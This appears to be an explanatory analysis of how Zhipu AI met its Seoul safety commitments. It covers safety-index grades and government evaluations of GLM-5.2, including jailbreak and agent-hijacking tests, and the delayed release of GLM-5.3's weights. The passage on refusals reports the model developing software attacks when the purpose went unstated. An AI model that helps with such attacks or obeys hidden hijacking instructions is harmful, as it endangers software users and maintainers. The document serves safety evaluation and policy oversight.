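Zhipu explained why it was keeping its AGI plan private by saying in 2025 that its models had not yet reached AGI, and in 2026 that the field was developing quickly and solutions were still uncertain. The Seoul text doesn't specifically require a plan for AGI, but signatories agreed to be open about how they manage severe risks, with exceptions for dangerous information and commercial secrets. Neither of Zhipu's reasons fits those exceptions.

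Zhipu gave a better answer than OpenAI on telling the authorities about a dangerous model. OpenAI said in both years that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body. If Zhipu's policy works as described, it would be a real step towards keeping the promise in paragraph VII to share information with trusted bodies.

### From a D to a D-minus

The institute gave Zhipu an overall D in its Winter 2025 index and a D- in Summer 2026. The D- corresponds to a score of 0.88 on a scale where an A is 4.0. Zhipu came fifth of nine companies, 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed.

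For the 2026 index, the institute gathered public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including Zeng Yi and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They judged each company against fixed standards but could decide which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged their grades. It also gave the experts notes on Chinese regulation so that they would not mark companies down for working under a system that relies less on public self-governance.

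Zhipu's best grade was a C- for current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy and past incidents. Meta got a D- in that area. Zhipu's D- for safety frameworks looks generous, since the company had not published a framework. The reviewers gave it some credit for having a dedicated safety team and for signing relevant commitments, though one of them dismissed the commitments as "generic".

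Zhipu got an F for risk assessment. Its technical report on GLM-5, its flagship model at the time, gave a score of 43.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real open-source software and presented this as a measure of ability. The institute found nothing in the report about the harm people could do by misusing that ability, which a risk assessment under paragraph I should address.

The Future of Life Institute considered Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and gave it credit for its incident response and its safeguards on internal use of models. But it criticised the company for leaving extreme risks to government guidance, which it called "complete passivity". Its first recommendation was that Zhipu publish a full safety framework.

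The institute acknowledges an obvious weakness in the grades, which is that it often can't tell from public documents whether a company does little or discloses little. If Zhipu has a good internal framework and runs serious tests, its low grades make it look more careless than it is. But the institute also has to take survey answers on trust, which can favour a company, as Zhipu's 2025 answer about its framework shows.

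The institute also rewards companies for cooperating with its own projects. Answering its survey and signing its October 2025 statement on superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, both count towards the grade for sharing information. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

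Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed that statement, while nobody in the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind did. He also signed the red lines in Beijing in 2024, which makes it harder to dismiss his concern as publicity for a single summit. But his signatures don't set a threshold for Zhipu's next model, and the company's corporate communications rarely mention catastrophic risks.

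### A listed company with the strongest open model

Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, becoming the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. Its market value rose from $7 billion at the listing to $65 billion in mid-July, and it was planning a second listing in Shanghai, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, although it had doubled every year since 2022.

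In paragraph VI, Zhipu promised enough resources to carry out the commitments. A company worth $65 billion could easily pay for a framework, whereas a small start-up might have cited a lack of staff. The listing may also have made it harder to hold back a model, because investors expected rapid growth and Zhipu had built its reputation abroad on open weights.

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, too late for the institute's index, which used evidence up to 3 June. CAISI assessed it within weeks. Its staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own servers without adding filters, as anyone who downloads it can. They left the developers' public safeguards on when testing the American models' refusals, but turned off the outer filters when measuring what those models could do.

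To put models on a common scale, CAISI used a statistical method first developed for examining people. Each model *i* gets an ability score, θ<sub>i</sub>, and each question *j* gets a difficulty score, δ<sub>j</sub>. The chance that the model answers correctly is then:

p<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. The probability is 50% when the model's ability equals the difficulty, and it rises as ability exceeds difficulty. CAISI fitted the scores to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks.

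By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Its hacking ability matched that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, both overall and at hacking.

GLM-5.2 was close to the best American models in mathematics and science, but much weaker on a private programming test that CAISI had written. It scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Zhipu had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

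A US government body is not an ideal judge of a company its own government has blacklisted, but others reached similar conclusions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at the time of its tests, and about equal to Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

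Zhipu could argue that the Seoul commitments did not cover GLM-5.2, because they apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was several months behind. On that reading, though, the commitments would apply only to the few companies in the lead. Zhipu had promised to publish a framework whether or not it was in the lead, and it was advertising GLM-5.2 as a rival to Anthropic's recent models.

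### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI's results on safeguards, summarised in the table, were mixed. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. An agent is a model that carries out tasks using software tools, and hijacking one means hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email, so that it works for an attacker.

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks | Refused most, even when testers used a public jailbreak |
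| Developing attacks on software as an agent | Never refused in ten tasks |
| Sensitive questions about biology | Answered less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones |
| Public methods of hijacking an agent | None succeeded |
| Hijacking attacks tailored to the model | Withstood more attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than American closed ones |

Zhipu had evidently done some useful safety work. Jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed, and so less useful to an attacker. The model's resistance to hijacking is also valuable, and should last longer than its refusals once the weights are public. People running agents want them to ignore an attacker's instructions, so they have no reason to train out this resistance, whereas an attacker running the model has every reason to remove its refusals.

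The refusals also depended heavily on how users worded their requests. GLM-5.2 usually refused requests that were openly malicious, but helped develop attacks when the purpose was not stated. Such requests are hard to judge because defenders use the same techniques to check their own software. A company can partly manage this by verifying who its customers are and giving some of them more access, but it can't do that for people who have downloaded the weights.

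SaferAI, the non-profit that helped G42 write its framework, was harsher. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or sensitive biology tasks in SaferAI's evaluation. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber test. SaferAI put GLM-5.2's capabilities in both areas only a few months behind those of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

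SaferAI's results on cyberattacks are compatible with CAISI's if SaferAI's tasks were technical assignments without an openly malicious purpose, since CAISI also saw no refusals on work of that kind. The difference on biology is harder to explain, because CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did decline some questions. The two evaluators probably asked about different things. They agree that the model was much more willing to help than its American competitors.

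CAISI tested only what people can get from GLM-5.2 by prompting it. As CAISI points out, people can also remove a downloaded model's refusals, so the test results show the least that a determined user could extract. Zhipu's own online service may be safer than the results suggest, because the company can add filters there and CAISI didn't test that service.

CAISI notes that Zhipu reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so outsiders had to do this work. That is the more basic problem for a Seoul signatory, because Zhipu had promised under paragraph I to assess such risks before release. It may have done so, but it published neither an assessment nor a threshold to compare with CAISI's findings.

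### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. This time it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Zhipu said it would therefore delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company also reserved the most sensitive attack features for security partners it had vetted, and added safeguards against malicious requests. The company launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux.

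Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that this was, to Wagner's knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of open weights. Concordia AI later wrote a framework with Zhipu staff, so it has ties to the company. Still, nobody appears to have produced an earlier example.

A delay like this gives software maintainers a chance to fix flaws before attackers get their own copies of the model, and gives the developer time to train in better refusals. But two weeks is short compared with the 90 days or so that security researchers commonly allow maintainers to fix a flaw before publishing it, and many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Restricting features to vetted partners also stops working once Zhipu releases the weights, unless it removes those abilities from them first.

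The delay can also be read as marketing. Warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking advertises its abilities to customers, and holding back the weights lets the company control access in the meantime. But the two-week delay also put Zhipu at a small disadvantage in a close race. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the model as effectively tied on a combined index of intelligence benchmarks with Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model, which comes from Moonshot AI, a company that has signed neither pledge.

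### Was it a threshold decision?

To make the kind of threshold decision described in the Seoul commitments, Zhipu would have published a limit before anyone knew how capable GLM-5.3 was. It might, for instance, have said that it would not release the weights of a model that could break into well-maintained software without expert help. Its testers would have measured how close GLM-5.3 came to that limit. Because Zhipu planned to release the weights, they would have ignored any filters on its servers and trained a private copy to attack software as well as it could.

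If the copy crossed the limit, Zhipu would have looked for changes to the model itself that would survive further training. If it found none, it would have withheld the weights. The release date would have depended on the results.

When Zhipu announced the delay in August, it also said how long it would last. This suggests that it had already decided to release the weights and wanted time to make the release safer. It might have extended the delay if the tests had gone badly, but it does not appear to have said what result would have made it do so. It also had not published a framework, so outsiders had no earlier promise to hold it to.

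The episode therefore fits paragraph III of the commitments, on applying safeguards, much better than paragraph IV, on refusing to release a model whose risk remains too high. It is still stronger evidence that Zhipu followed through than anything in its survey answers, because the company publicly changed its release plans and cited a severe risk as the reason.

Part of the risk that worried Zhipu in August was already present in the weights of GLM-5.2, which it had released for anyone to download in June. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the newer model's improvements in coding and in work as an agent came entirely from further training of GLM-5.2. Another group would have needed suitable data, skill and computing power to get similar results, so the delay still served some purpose.

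The test that Zhipu described in 2025 is meant to catch this. If its staff had trained a copy of GLM-5.2 for cyberattacks before releasing the model, they would have had some warning of what GLM-5.3 could do. They may have run that test, but Zhipu's apparent answer in the 2026 survey, which the institute collected shortly before GLM-5.2 came out, did not include cyberattacks.

The open-weight framework that Zhipu staff and Concordia AI published in November 2026 covers much of what was missing in August, including when to suspend a release. Zhipu could use it to belatedly fulfil its 2024 promise by committing to apply the framework's red lines to its own models and reporting where each model stands against them. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done either.
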